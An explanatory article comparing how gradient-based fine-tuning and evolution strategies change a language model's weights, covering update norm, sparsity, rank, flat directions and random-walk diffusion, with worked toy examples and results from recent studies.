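# How gradient-based and noise-driven fine-tuning change a neural network's weights

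## Fine-tuning, weight updates and four meanings of "low-dimensional"

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already been trained. A laboratory first trains a large language model on a vast amount of text, at great expense, and then uses a much smaller amount of training to make it follow instructions or solve arithmetic puzzles, for example. Fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it outputs for a given input. Most of these parameters are weights, which are arranged in rectangular tables called weight matrices. A language model has a hundred or more of these matrices.

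Engineers have two broad ways of finding the new parameter values. Gradient-based fine-tuning calculates which way to move each parameter to improve performance. Noise-driven fine-tuning makes random changes to all the parameters at once, scores the changed models, and moves the parameters towards those of the models that did well. Both can bring a model to about the same accuracy on a task, but they change the weights differently. Researchers often describe the gradient-based changes as "targeted" or "low-dimensional" and the noise-driven ones as diffuse. Each of those words covers several claims, and one can be true of a weight update when the others are false.

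A model can be pictured as a point θ in a space with one axis per parameter. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, that space has 4,022,468,096 axes. Fine-tuning moves the point from its pretrained position to a new one. The weight update Δθ is the vector between them, calculated as the parameters after fine-tuning minus the parameters before. For a single weight matrix W, the corresponding part of Δθ is ΔW, a matrix of the same shape.

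Fine-tuning updates are usually small compared with the starting weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning for language models, reports that 200 steps of training on mathematics changed the main weight matrices of a 14-billion-parameter model by roughly a thousandth of their norm. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compared released models with their bases by the cosine between the two sets of weights, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine was at least 0.99 for seven ordinary pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. It was only 0.20 to 0.60 for specialist mathematics and coding models, whose developers had trained them on far more data, so their updates were not small.

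Near the starting point, a smooth function is close to its straight-line approximation, so the effect of a short enough move depends mostly on the slopes there. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports evidence that reinforcement learning stays within that range. The model's internal features shifted much less than under training on example answers, and the paper concludes that a straight-line approximation describes the tuned model well. This gives some support for reasoning about fine-tuning with slopes and curvatures measured at the start, though the support is weaker for training on example answers.

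### Two ways to choose a step

Gradient-based training needs a loss L, a single number that is lower when the model does better. The gradient ∇L is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases while the others stay put. Backpropagation, a calculation that runs backwards through the network, produces the whole list in one pass. The step is then

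θ ← θ − η∇L

where the learning rate η sets how far to go. Working optimizers such as AdamW rescale the entries before taking the step, but the gradient still supplies the information.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example answers. The model reads a prompt and assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the example answer. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lowering it makes the example answers more likely. One of Altaf's runs is typical of small SFT runs. It used 10,000 instructions with answers, made three passes through the data in about 1,850 steps, and counted only the answer tokens in the loss.

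Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that requires a way to score the model's answers but no example answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer receives a reward R. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Backpropagation computes how to change the parameters so that tokens in answers with positive advantages become more probable and tokens in answers with negative advantages become less probable. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt don't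 change the parameters.

GRPO is often used with two mechanisms that discourage large changes to the model. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set ratio since the answers were sampled. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much one model's output probabilities differ from another's, discourages drift from a reference model. Many practitioners leave this penalty out. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) turned it off in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* to compare GRPO with a noise-driven method on equal terms.

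That method is evolution strategies (ES), an old family of algorithms that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied to all the weights of models with billions of parameters. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw N random vectors ε₁ … ε_N, each with an independent draw from a bell curve for every parameter in the model.
2. For each vector, make a copy of the model at θ + σε_i, where σ is a small noise scale, and let the copy answer a batch of prompts. Its total score is R_i.
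3. Standardise the N scores to Z_i = (R_i − mean) / (standard deviation).
4. Move the model by the score-weighted average of the noise: θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Z_i ε_i, where α sets the step size.

With only two copies, the better one gets Z = +1 and the worse one gets Z = −1. The model therefore moves by (α/2)(ε₁ − ε₂), towards the better copy's random vector ε₁ and away from the worse copy's ε₂. Practically every entry of that difference is nonzero, so the step slightly changes almost all the weights, including those that did not affect the difference in score.

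Qiu and colleagues used a population of only N = 30 copies. The result surprised people because earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies on networks of at most a few million parameters. The researchers also had each copy always choose its most probable next token, so that differences in reward could come only from differences in the weights. ES saves much memory because it needs no backward pass, but it must run many copies of the model forwards.

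GRPO and ES both normalize rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, but they apply randomness in different places. GRPO samples different responses from one model, then uses the gradient to calculate how each weight contributed to them. ES randomly changes the weights to create different models, and estimates each weight's effect from only 30 scores, which also depend on every other weight.

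### Slope, curvature and flat directions

Suppose a toy model has three parameters, x, y and z, and the loss L = ½(4x² + y²), which does not depend on z. At the point (1, 1, 1) the gradient is (4, 1, 0), so the loss is steep along x, less steep along y and flat along z.

Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes along a direction. Here it is 4 along x, 1 along y and 0 along z. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction. The toy Hessian has 4, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Hessian of a four-billion-parameter model has about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to write out, so researchers estimate parts of it.

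The z axis is a flat direction, meaning that moving along it doesn't change the loss. A direction with zero curvature isn't always flat, because a loss that falls at a constant rate also has zero curvature. But in a bowl whose lowest point is level, like the toy loss, every direction with zero curvature is flat. Hoy and colleagues build their theory on such a bowl, with d parameters and a loss that curves in only r directions, where r is far smaller than d. The other d − r directions are flat for the task, but they may not be flat for other things the model can do, and much of the argument about forgetting depends on that.

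### What "targeted" can mean

The simplest claim is that the update is short. Its length, called the update norm, is the straight-line distance between the old and new weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of every parameter's squared change. For a single matrix, this is called the Frobenius norm. The norm doesn't show how the change is distributed across the weights. In a model with four billion parameters, an update of norm 1 could be one weight changing by 1 or every weight changing by about 0.000016.

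A different claim is that the update changes few weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, define update sparsity as one minus the fraction of parameters that changed, and treat two stored values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. The result depends on the test chosen, so a sparsity figure means little unless the test is stated. *What Broke & Why* counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than one percent of the standard deviation of the original weights around it, and under that test no weight changed in either of the two models examined. Update sparsity also describes only the update, so a model whose update is 90 percent zeros is still full of nonzero weights.

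Rank describes the structure of a single matrix. A weight matrix turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, and ΔW is the change in that operation. If ΔW has rank one, it responds to a single pattern in the input and adds a multiple of a single pattern to the output. Any matrix is a sum of such rank-one pieces, and the singular value decomposition is the standard way to choose them so that they are mutually perpendicular. The singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are the strengths of these pieces. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the squares of the singular values add up to the squared norm. So a matrix can have full rank even when two or three pieces account for most of its squared norm. One measure of this concentration is the stable rank, which is the squared norm divided by s₁².

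Finally, "low-dimensional" may mean that the update lies in a small subspace of the whole parameter space. A subspace is everything reachable by combining a fixed set of directions, like a line or a plane through the origin. Every update lies in some one-dimensional subspace, namely the line through the origin in its own direction, so the claim is informative only if the subspace is identified from something other than the update itself. For instance, it could be built from the directions along which the task's loss has curvature, or from the directions that other training runs followed.

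Small matrices are enough to show how the claims differ. All four updates below have the same norm, √3 or about 1.73. In one hypothetical task, the loss depends only on the top-left weight, and in another it depends only on the sum of all nine weights. Each task thus has one relevant direction and eight flat ones, and the last two columns give the share of each update's squared norm that falls in the relevant direction.

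| Update ΔW (3×3) | Entries unchanged | Rank | Relevant share, top-left task | Relevant share, sum task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 6 of 9 | 3 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.577 in every entry | 0 of 9 | 1 | 11% | 100% |
| 1.73 in the top-left corner, 0 elsewhere | 8 of 9 | 1 | 100% | 11% |
| −⅓ on the diagonal, ⅔ elsewhere | 0 of 9 | 3 | 4% | 33% |

The diagonal update is sparse but has full rank, while the uniform update is dense but has rank one. Multiplying any update in the table by 100 changes its norm but none of the other properties listed. The uniform update changes every weight and is still perfectly aimed at the sum task, so a dense update can be perfectly targeted in terms of its effect on the loss.

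Having low rank is also independent of lying in a small subspace. The multiples of the diagonal matrix form a one-dimensional subspace, but all of them except zero have full rank. Conversely, a 3×3 matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank one, but matrices of this kind together span the whole nine-dimensional space. So even if every ΔW in a model has low rank, the updates may not lie in any small subspace fixed in advance.

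Real updates show the same distinctions. After GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Mukherjee and colleagues counted 68.5 percent of the weights as unchanged, while the rank of the update matrices averaged 99.4 percent of the maximum. Like the diagonal example, the update was sparse but nearly full rank. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to make fine-tuning more efficient, freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. Its updates are low rank by construction but generally dense in the matrices they modify.

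Yet researchers don't always keep these claims separate. Altaf notes that readers take a low-rank update as a sign of "a small, targeted change", which confuses rank with size. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, measured norm and sparsity, and read the sparsity of GRPO's updates as agreeing with the idea that gradients concentrate change in "task-relevant subspaces". Sparsity can't establish this, because two thirds of the entries in the table's diagonal update are zero, yet two thirds of its squared length is irrelevant to either task. Hoy and colleagues point out that the norm alone conflates different kinds of change, but they still describe GRPO's updates as "concentrated in a sparse, low-rank subspace". When Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, call reinforcement learning "sparse and targeted",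 they are describing the model's outputs rather than its weights, and mean that its predictions change at a small share of tokens.

Hoy and colleagues trained the same four-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game with ES and with GRPO. The two versions reached nearly equal accuracy, but the ES model moved 87 units from its starting point and the GRPO model moved 1. We can conclude from these distances only that the GRPO update was shorter. Whether gradient-based updates also change few weights depends heavily on the number format and the test. They are not low-rank by a strict count, although a few directions are larger than the rest. It is hardest to check whether they stay within a small subspace defined by the task, because nobody can write down that subspace for a model of this size.

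## Why a gradient step leaves irrelevant directions alone

The slope of the loss along a direction is the dot product of that direction with the gradient. If the loss is flat along a direction, this dot product is zero, so a gradient step has no component in that direction. For example, the toy loss L = ½(4x² + y²) does not depend on z, so gradient descent never changes z.

A gradient step leaves irrelevant directions alone, which is the main theoretical reason to expect gradient-based fine-tuning to make short updates in directions that matter to the task. The reasoning is exact for a few simple models and approximate for neural networks. On its own, it doesn't imply that an update changes few weights or has low rank.

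### A bowl with flat directions

Take a bowl-shaped loss with d parameters, and measure positions along the Hessian's eigenvectors, the perpendicular directions in which the curvatures act independently. The loss is then

L = ½(λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + … + λ_d a_d²)

where a_k is the distance from the bottom along direction k and λ_k is the curvature there. Suppose that r of the curvatures are positive and the other d − r are zero. The slope along direction k is λ_k a_k, so a step with learning rate η gives

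a_k ← (1 − ηλ_k) a_k

Each gradient step shrinks the distance to the minimum along each curved direction by that direction's own constant factor. Flat directions have a factor of 1, so values along them stay where they started. The table shows this for the toy model with η = 0.2 and an extra parameter q with curvature 0.01. Every parameter starts at 1.

| Parameter | Curvature | Factor per step | Value after 10 steps | Value after 100 steps |
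|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 0.2 | 0.0000001 | 0 (to ten places) |
| y | 1 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.0000000002 |
| q | 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The loss curves only weakly along q, so in 100 steps q covers less than a fifth of the distance to the minimum. A short training run therefore barely changes the weights along nearly flat directions either.

Hoy and colleagues use this calculation to describe the gradient-based side of their comparison. The displacement lies entirely within the r curved directions, and its squared length grows with r, not with the total number of parameters. The learning rate has to stay below 2/λ_k in every curved direction. At η = 0.6, the factor along x would be −1.4, so x would overshoot the minimum and land further from it each time. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but Hoy and colleagues trained their GRPO model with AdamW, which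 rescales the gradient and so can move the weights along flat directions.

### More weights than examples

Linear regression shows where flat directions come from. A model with weights w predicts w·x for an input x, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors over n examples with targets y_i. The gradient is

∇L = Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i

Each step therefore adds some multiple of each training input to the weights, so the total change is always a linear combination of the n inputs. Moving w in a direction perpendicular to all of them changes no prediction on the training data. When the number of weights d exceeds n, there are at least d − n independent flat directions like this.

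Here is a case with two examples and five weights:

- Input x₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), with target 3
- Input x₂ = (0, 0, 1, 2, 0), with target 6
- Starting weights w₀ = (1, 0, 1, 0, 3)

Both predictions start at 1, which is 2 below the first target and 5 below the second. With η = 0.1, the first step adds 0.1 × (2x₁ + 5x₂) = (0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 0), which reduces the gaps to 1.6 and 2.5. As training continues, the total change approaches x₁ + x₂ = (1, 1, 1, 2, 0). The final weights, (2, 1, 2, 2, 3), fit both targets.

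Four of the five weights have changed, but the model has moved only within the plane defined by the two inputs. Movement in any of the three flat directions would have changed the fifth weight, the difference between the first two weights, or twice the third weight minus the fourth, and these three quantities are unchanged.

Infinitely many settings of the weights fit the two examples, and plain gradient descent ends at the one closest to the start. Any other solution differs from this one by a vector perpendicular to both inputs. The displacement from the start to the gradient descent solution is a combination of the inputs, so the two vectors are perpendicular, and by Pythagoras the other solution must be further from the start. The shortest update may not be the sparsest. For example, (3, 0, 1, 2.5, 3) fits both targets and changes only two weights, but it is 3.2 from the start, while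 the gradient descent solution is 2.6 away.

The solution depends on the starting point. If the fifth weight had started at −7, it would have ended at −7. In fine-tuning, the starting point is the pretrained model, so the weights keep their pretrained values along the flat directions. Training on randomly chosen examples at each step doesn't change this, because each example adds only a multiple of its own input to the weights.

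### Treating a network as linear

The output f of a neural network is not linear in its weights. But near the starting weights θ₀, one can approximate it as

f(θ₀ + Δθ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + ∇f(θ₀; x)·Δθ

This is linear regression again, with the gradient of the output, ∇f(θ₀; x), in place of the input. If the approximation holds throughout training, plain gradient descent can only change the weights by a linear combination of the training examples' output gradients. With a squared-error loss, it ends at the weights closest to the pretrained ones among all those that fit the examples. Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, write this weight change for a single layer as J⁺Z. Here J stacks the output gradients of all the examples, Z lists the errors before fine-tuning, and J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J, which gives the smallest change that fits. The loss used in SFT can keep falling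 indefinitely as the model becomes more certain of the example answers, so the final weights also depend on when training stops.

Suppose a model with 125 million parameters is fine-tuned to classify reviews using 16 positive and 16 negative examples, and produces two scores for each review. There are 64 output gradients, one for each score, so in the linear approximation the update lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, out of 125 million.

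In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether real fine-tuning fits this picture. They tuned RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in blanks in text, on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. In eight of the tasks, the linear formula consistently accounted for the improvement and the output gradients stayed about the same during training. When classifying the sentiment of film reviews with 16 examples per label, a linear method built from the starting gradients reached 88.3 percent accuracy, compared with 89.0 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. When sorting questions by type, the linear method reached 56.0 percent, compared with 80.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

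The criteria were lenient. A task passed the linearity test if the linear approximation recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the researchers chose such thresholds by hand. They suspect that unnatural prompts caused the failures. Successful tasks resembled the blank-filling from pretraining, while the prompt for sorting questions was just a colon. Consistent with this, their theory shows that fine-tuning a very wide network stays nearly linear if the pretrained network can already almost solve the task. It is less clear that this result applies to the arithmetic game in Hoy and colleagues' study, where GRPO raised accuracy from 20.5 to 74.5 percent.

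Another approach is to make fine-tuning more linear by penalizing the squared distance from the starting weights. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They prove that the distance has a fixed upper limit with the penalty, whereas their limit without it grows in proportion to training time. When they tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA and tested it on judging whether sentences are grammatical, a moderate penalty cut the distance from 0.96 to 0.35 and brought the outputs closer to those of the linear model, with hardly any change in accuracy. A penalty five times stronger lowered accuracy from about 80 to 75 percent.

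The sentiment results were less consistent. Weak penalties reduced the distance but widened the gap between the real and linear models compared with no penalty, and only the stronger penalties narrowed it. The experiments suggest that good solutions exist close to the pretrained weights, but they don't establish that ordinary fine-tuning is linear, and the authors say it need not be.

Both studies used a small model and classification tasks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* gives evidence that reinforcement learning stays near the straight-line range in larger models.

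### The gradient of a single layer

A layer multiplies its input vector x by the weight matrix W to produce y = Wx. Backpropagation computes an error vector δ for the layer, where each entry is the rate at which the loss changes with the corresponding entry of y. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is δ_i x_j, so the gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product δxᵀ.

For instance, if x = (1, 0, 2) and δ = (0.5, −1), the gradient has rows (0.5, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −2). One row is a multiple of the other, so the matrix has rank one. After a gradient step, the layer's response to another input v changes by −ηδ(x·v). The response to (2, 0, −1), which is perpendicular to x, doesn't change. As long as the rest of the network stays fixed, any change to W that doesn't affect the layer's response to the training inputs leaves the task loss the same, and a gradient step has no component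 along such a change.

A language model passes a separate vector through the layer for each token, so the gradient for a batch is a sum of outer products:

∇_W L = Σ δ_t x_tᵀ

The rank of this sum is at most the number of tokens, but realistic batches contain too many tokens for this limit to matter. Hoy and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, each up to 1,024 tokens long, so a single prompt could supply more than 8,000 outer products. Llama 3 8B, a common open-weight model, has a hidden width of 4,096, and a square matrix of that width can't have a rank above 4,096 regardless of the number of tokens. Further training steps add more outer products.

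If the gradient nevertheless has low rank, or nearly so, the reason must be that the inputs or the errors are correlated. Suppose each input is a shared vector m plus a small individual part e_t. The gradient is then

(Σ δ_t) mᵀ + Σ δ_t e_tᵀ

The term containing m has rank one no matter how many tokens there are. It dominates if the individual parts are small enough and the errors don't cancel out.

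Recent theory makes this dependence explicit for transformers, the architecture of current language models. Their attention layers combine information from different tokens. *MSign* (2026) proves that if the matrix of token vectors entering an attention layer and the matrix of errors coming back to it both have rank at most r, so do the gradients of the layer's four weight matrices. *DiaBlo* (Gurses, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same structure to justify training only the blocks along the diagonal of each weight matrix. If the inputs and errors have low enough rank, then wherever the gradient is zero on those blocks, it is generally zero on the whole matrix. Both results assume that the inputs and errors have low rank. Gurses and colleagues cite earlier measurements for this assumption and also test it.

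*Gradient-Free Optimization for Matrix functions* (2026) defines a gradient as approximately low-rank if subtracting its best rank-r approximation leaves a remainder no larger than a small fraction of the original. The paper applies this test to 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention layers, with a rank of four and a remainder of at most 5 percent. The gradients passed for 83 percent of the matrices that compute queries, 59 percent of those that compute keys, and 58 percent of those that compute values.

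### Theories that predict low rank

Why should the inputs and errors line up? The clearest answers come from networks much simpler than a transformer. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed the first gradient step of a two-layer network with random weights, random bell-curve inputs and a single output. At the start the outputs are close to zero, so the errors are almost equal to the targets. The gradient of the first layer is therefore close to a multiple of

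(Xᵀy) aᵀ

where Xᵀy is the sum of the training inputs weighted by their targets, and a holds the weights of the second layer. The step moves the weights of every neuron along the same input direction, in different amounts. With n examples, the remainder shrinks relative to the gradient roughly as 1/√n.

This result concerns the largest singular value of the remainder, so the gradient can still have full rank. But its stable rank stays small because its Frobenius norm is of the same order as its largest singular value.

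Real inputs are rarely so uniform. In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) studied inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, with one direction dominant. They found that the gradient is close to rank one or rank two, depending on how dominant that direction is. One component depends on how the errors correlate with the rest of the input. Another points along the dominant input direction, even if that direction has little to do with the targets. With ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the component driven by errors becomes relatively weaker. A gradient can have low rank because one direction dominates the inputs, so low rank alone isn't evidence that an update follows the directions that matter to the task.

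A different explanation comes from deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices without any nonlinear functions between them. The gradient of one matrix contains the others as factors, so components that are already large grow faster. The simplest case is a product p = ab with a = b, a target s and the loss ½(p − s)². If the steps are tiny, p grows at the rate 2p(s − p), which at first is nearly proportional to p. Suppose two components both start at 0.001, the first with a target of 2 and the second with a target of 1. When the first is halfway to its target, the second has covered only about 4 percent of the way to its own. A matrix with these two components would then be nearly rank one.

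Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, trace research on low-rank structure from matrix factorisation (Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) to deep linear networks (Arora and colleagues, 2019). In 2023 and 2024, Yaras and colleagues proved that gradient descent updates each matrix of a deep linear network within a fixed small subspace. The starting weights and the first gradient determine this subspace, so you can calculate it before training.

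Xu and colleagues extend the result to networks with nonlinear activations. In a linear network with K outputs, every error vector in a hidden layer is a fixed linear transformation of the K output errors, so these vectors span at most K dimensions however large the batch is. A nonlinear activation disturbs this pattern, but a smooth one disturbs it less than ReLU does. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, the researchers bound how much each step can change the weights outside a block of dimension 2K. In experiments with deeper networks, most of the change also fell within the predicted subspaces, though less of it did with the optimizers Adam and Muon.

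They then built networks confined to the predicted subspaces. In networks that classify images of clothing into ten categories, they replaced inner 784 × 784 matrices with 20 × 20 ones. The small networks matched the full ones almost exactly, while networks of the same size in randomly chosen subspaces got stuck at much worse solutions. This is unusually good evidence that updates lie in a small subspace, because the researchers identified the subspace before seeing the update.

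These theories don't transfer directly to fine-tuning a language model. They mostly concern networks that start from random or small weights, while fine-tuning starts from pretrained ones. In the deep linear case, the low-rank bias applies to the weight matrices themselves, not to ΔW, the change that fine-tuning makes. Xu and colleagues' theory also assumes fewer than half as many outputs as inputs, but a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, so it has far more outputs than its hidden width. Transformers may have other sources of low rank. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) cites theoretical work that traces a low-rank bias in attention to weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training regardless of the gradient.

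### Where the argument weakens

A direction that is flat at the start may not stay flat. For example, suppose a model with two parameters, x and z, has output x(1 + z), a target of 2, and a loss equal to half the squared error. At x = 0 the output is zero for every value of z, so the loss is flat along z. But a gradient step with η = 0.1 from x = z = 0 moves x to 0.2, where the slope along z is −0.36, so the next step changes z.

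LoRA normally begins in this situation because the matrix it adds is the product of two smaller matrices, one of which starts at zero. The other has no gradient until that one changes. Similarly, as training changes an ordinary network's early layers, the later layers receive different inputs, and changes to their weights that would have had no effect begin to have one. Malladi and colleagues' condition that output gradients stay fixed is a check on this problem, but their threshold allowed substantial changes.

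A direction can also be flat on average without being flat for each example. Suppose a model can phrase its answers in two ways that are equally likely to be right. Making one phrasing more common doesn't change the expected reward, so this direction is flat for the task. But GRPO estimates the slope from a few sampled answers. If most of the wrong answers in one group happen to use one phrasing, the step makes that phrasing less likely. The opposite may happen in another group, and over many steps the model drifts at random between the two. Gradient steps can therefore still cause diffusion, but only along directions that change the model's outputs on the training prompts, which are a much narrower set than all directions in parameter space.

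Flatness is also relative to the training data. In the regression example, training changed the prediction for the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) from 1 to 2, although that input was not in the data. The prediction for (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) stayed at 3 because that input is perpendicular to both training inputs. The same holds for a network in the linear approximation, with output gradients in place of inputs. If the output gradients for a history question overlap with those for arithmetic prompts, training on arithmetic can change the answer to the history question, even when every step stays within the directions that matter for arithmetic.

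## Why evolution strategies drift in every direction

An ES step is a weighted average of random vectors, so it has a component along practically every direction, including flat directions, where a gradient step has none. Averaging 30 random vectors leaves much of the randomness in place, and it accumulates from step to step. Hoy and colleagues derived a formula that predicts how far this randomness moves the weights from only the step size, the population size, the number of steps and the number of parameters. Its predictions were within about 2 percent of the distance their ES models' weights moved.

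### The random walk

On a flat reward landscape, no change to the weights affects the expected reward, so the N copies' scores differ only by luck. The ES step is still the score-weighted average of the random vectors, (α/N) Σ Z_i ε_i. For a single weight, this is a sum of N independent draws from a bell curve, each multiplied by (α/N)Z_i. Because the scores are unrelated to the draws, the variance of the sum is (α²/N²) Σ Z_i². Standardising the scores makes Σ Z_i² equal to N, so the step in every weight has variance α²/N.

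The result does not depend on the raw scores, because standardising gives the copies' scores the same spread whether they differ slightly or a lot. An ES step therefore has the same typical size whether the scores contain a great deal of information or none.

The squared length of a step is the sum of d squared changes, or α²d/N on average. Each step uses fresh noise, so successive steps are as likely to point together as apart, and their squared lengths simply add up. After T steps the expected squared distance from the start is

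α²Td/N

The distance itself grows with the square root of T, so a model needs four times as many steps to drift twice as far.

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30 on a model with d = 4.02 billion parameters. A typical weight therefore moves by the square root of α²/N, or about 0.00014, in one step. Across all the weights, the squared distance from the starting point grows by 75.4 per step. The distance should therefore be about 87 after 100 steps and 174 after 400. Although the steps are random, the distance is highly predictable because random differences average out over four billion weights. On a perfectly flat landscape, the squared distance would typically vary by only about 0.002 percent between runs.

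### Adding a slope

Suppose the reward rises steadily along one direction and is flat along all the others. Copies whose random vectors point partly uphill score better on average. Those vectors get positive weights, so the average step points slightly uphill.

How far uphill depends on the signal fraction s, the share of the variance in scores that comes from the slope rather than from luck. The average uphill movement is α√s per step. In each of the other d − 1 directions, the step is still pure noise with variance α²/N. The expected fraction of a step's squared length that lies along the gradient is

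(1 + (N + 1)s) / (d + (N + 1)s)

With no signal, this fraction is 1/d, the share any single direction would get by chance. If luck plays no part in the scores, s is 1, and the fraction for Hoy and colleagues' model is 32 divided by 4.02 billion, or about eight billionths, which is only 32 times the fraction with no signal.

The fraction for a single step understates what ES achieves over a whole run, because uphill movements reinforce one another while random ones partly cancel. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, T steps carry the model αT√s uphill. The diffusion, meaning the accumulated random movement, is α√(Td/N). Dividing the second by the first, with s at its maximum of 1, gives

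diffusion / signal = √(d / NT)

The product NT is the total number of copies tested. In 100 steps, ES tests 3,000 copies, far too few to explore four billion dimensions. The diffusion is 87 units long and the signal is at most 0.075, a ratio of about 1,160. Taking twice as many steps of half the size would keep the signal the same and shrink the diffusion by a factor of √2. Doubling the population instead would have the same effect and require the same number of tests.

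### Adding curvature

On a bowl-shaped loss with flat directions, ES behaves like gradient descent with added noise. Along the direction with curvature λ_k, the distance a_k from the bottom changes at each step as

a_k ← γ_k a_k + noise, with γ_k = 1 − (ασ/σ_R) λ_k

where σ is the noise scale of the copies and σ_R is the standard deviation of their scores. This is the gradient descent formula with ασ/σ_R as the learning rate, plus a fresh random change of variance α²/N. The factor γ_k shrinks the noise left over from earlier steps as well as the original distance, so curvature stops the noise from building up.

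The toy loss from the previous section shows the effect. The table uses the same four parameters and learning rate of 0.2, and gives the variance of the accumulated noise as a multiple of the variance from one step.

| Parameter | Curvature | Factor γ | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| y | 1 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
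| q | 0.01 | 0.998 | 9.8 | 83 | 250 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |

The noise along x and y reaches its limit almost at once, but along z it grows forever. In a run of 100 steps, the nearly flat parameter q is hard to tell apart from z.

Hoy and colleagues use this model to split an ES update into signal and diffusion. The signal is the movement towards the bottom of the bowl and, like a gradient descent update, lies within the r curved directions. The diffusion is the accumulated noise, which covers all d directions. The expected squared distance is therefore α²T(d − r)/N plus a term that grows with r. If r is far smaller than d, the first term makes up almost all of the total.

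The model simplifies ES by holding σ_R fixed, although the spread of the scores changes as the network improves. It also leaves out the extra noise that curvature adds to the scores, which makes the slope harder to detect. If the loss curves downwards along some direction, γ exceeds 1 and both the signal and the noise grow exponentially. Such directions may well exist, because a pretrained network isn't at the bottom of a new task's loss.

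### Distances in a four-billion-parameter model

To compare ES with GRPO, Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks, with 200 training prompts for each. The tasks were mathematics problems, multiple-choice chemistry questions, yes-or-no questions about short passages (BoolQ), and Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

When the researchers trained a separate model for each task, 100 steps of ES slightly beat GRPO on Countdown (75.1 against 74.5 percent) and BoolQ, and beat it by almost four points on mathematics. On chemistry, ES reached only 68.1 percent after 100 steps, against GRPO's 74.9, and needed 300 steps to overtake it. The researchers estimate that 100 steps of ES took 3.7 times as much computation as the GRPO run.

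They then used each method to train one model on the four tasks in succession, and measured its distance from the original weights after each task. The predictions in this table come from the random-walk formula.

| After training on | Total ES steps | Predicted ES distance | Measured ES distance | GRPO distance | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 | 87 |
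| Mathematics | 200 | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 | 107 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 | 91 |
| BoolQ | 400 | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 | 94 |

The formula takes no account of the tasks, and moving from arithmetic to chemistry made no visible difference to the ES distance.

In separate runs of 500 steps on a single reasoning task, the squared distance grew almost perfectly linearly. It grew by 72.7 per step for Qwen, against a prediction of 75.4, and by 61.7 per step for Llama-3.2-3B, a slightly smaller model from Meta, against a prediction of 60.2.

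GRPO's distance levelled off after about 50 steps. By step 79, ES had moved about 72 times as far as GRPO in Qwen and about 54 times as far in Llama. (The paper's figures of 5,200 and 2,900 are ratios of squared distances.) Hoy and colleagues take the plateau as a sign that gradient-based updates stay within a small subspace, but their learning rate schedule could also explain it. They reduced GRPO's learning rate steadily to zero over the run, which would make any optimizer stop moving, while they kept the ES step size constant.

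### Why the prediction fits so well

ES would travel almost the same distance on practically any landscape. The close fit is therefore weak evidence that the landscape is almost flat for the large weight matrices, which hold nearly all the parameters, although the researchers see it as confirmation.

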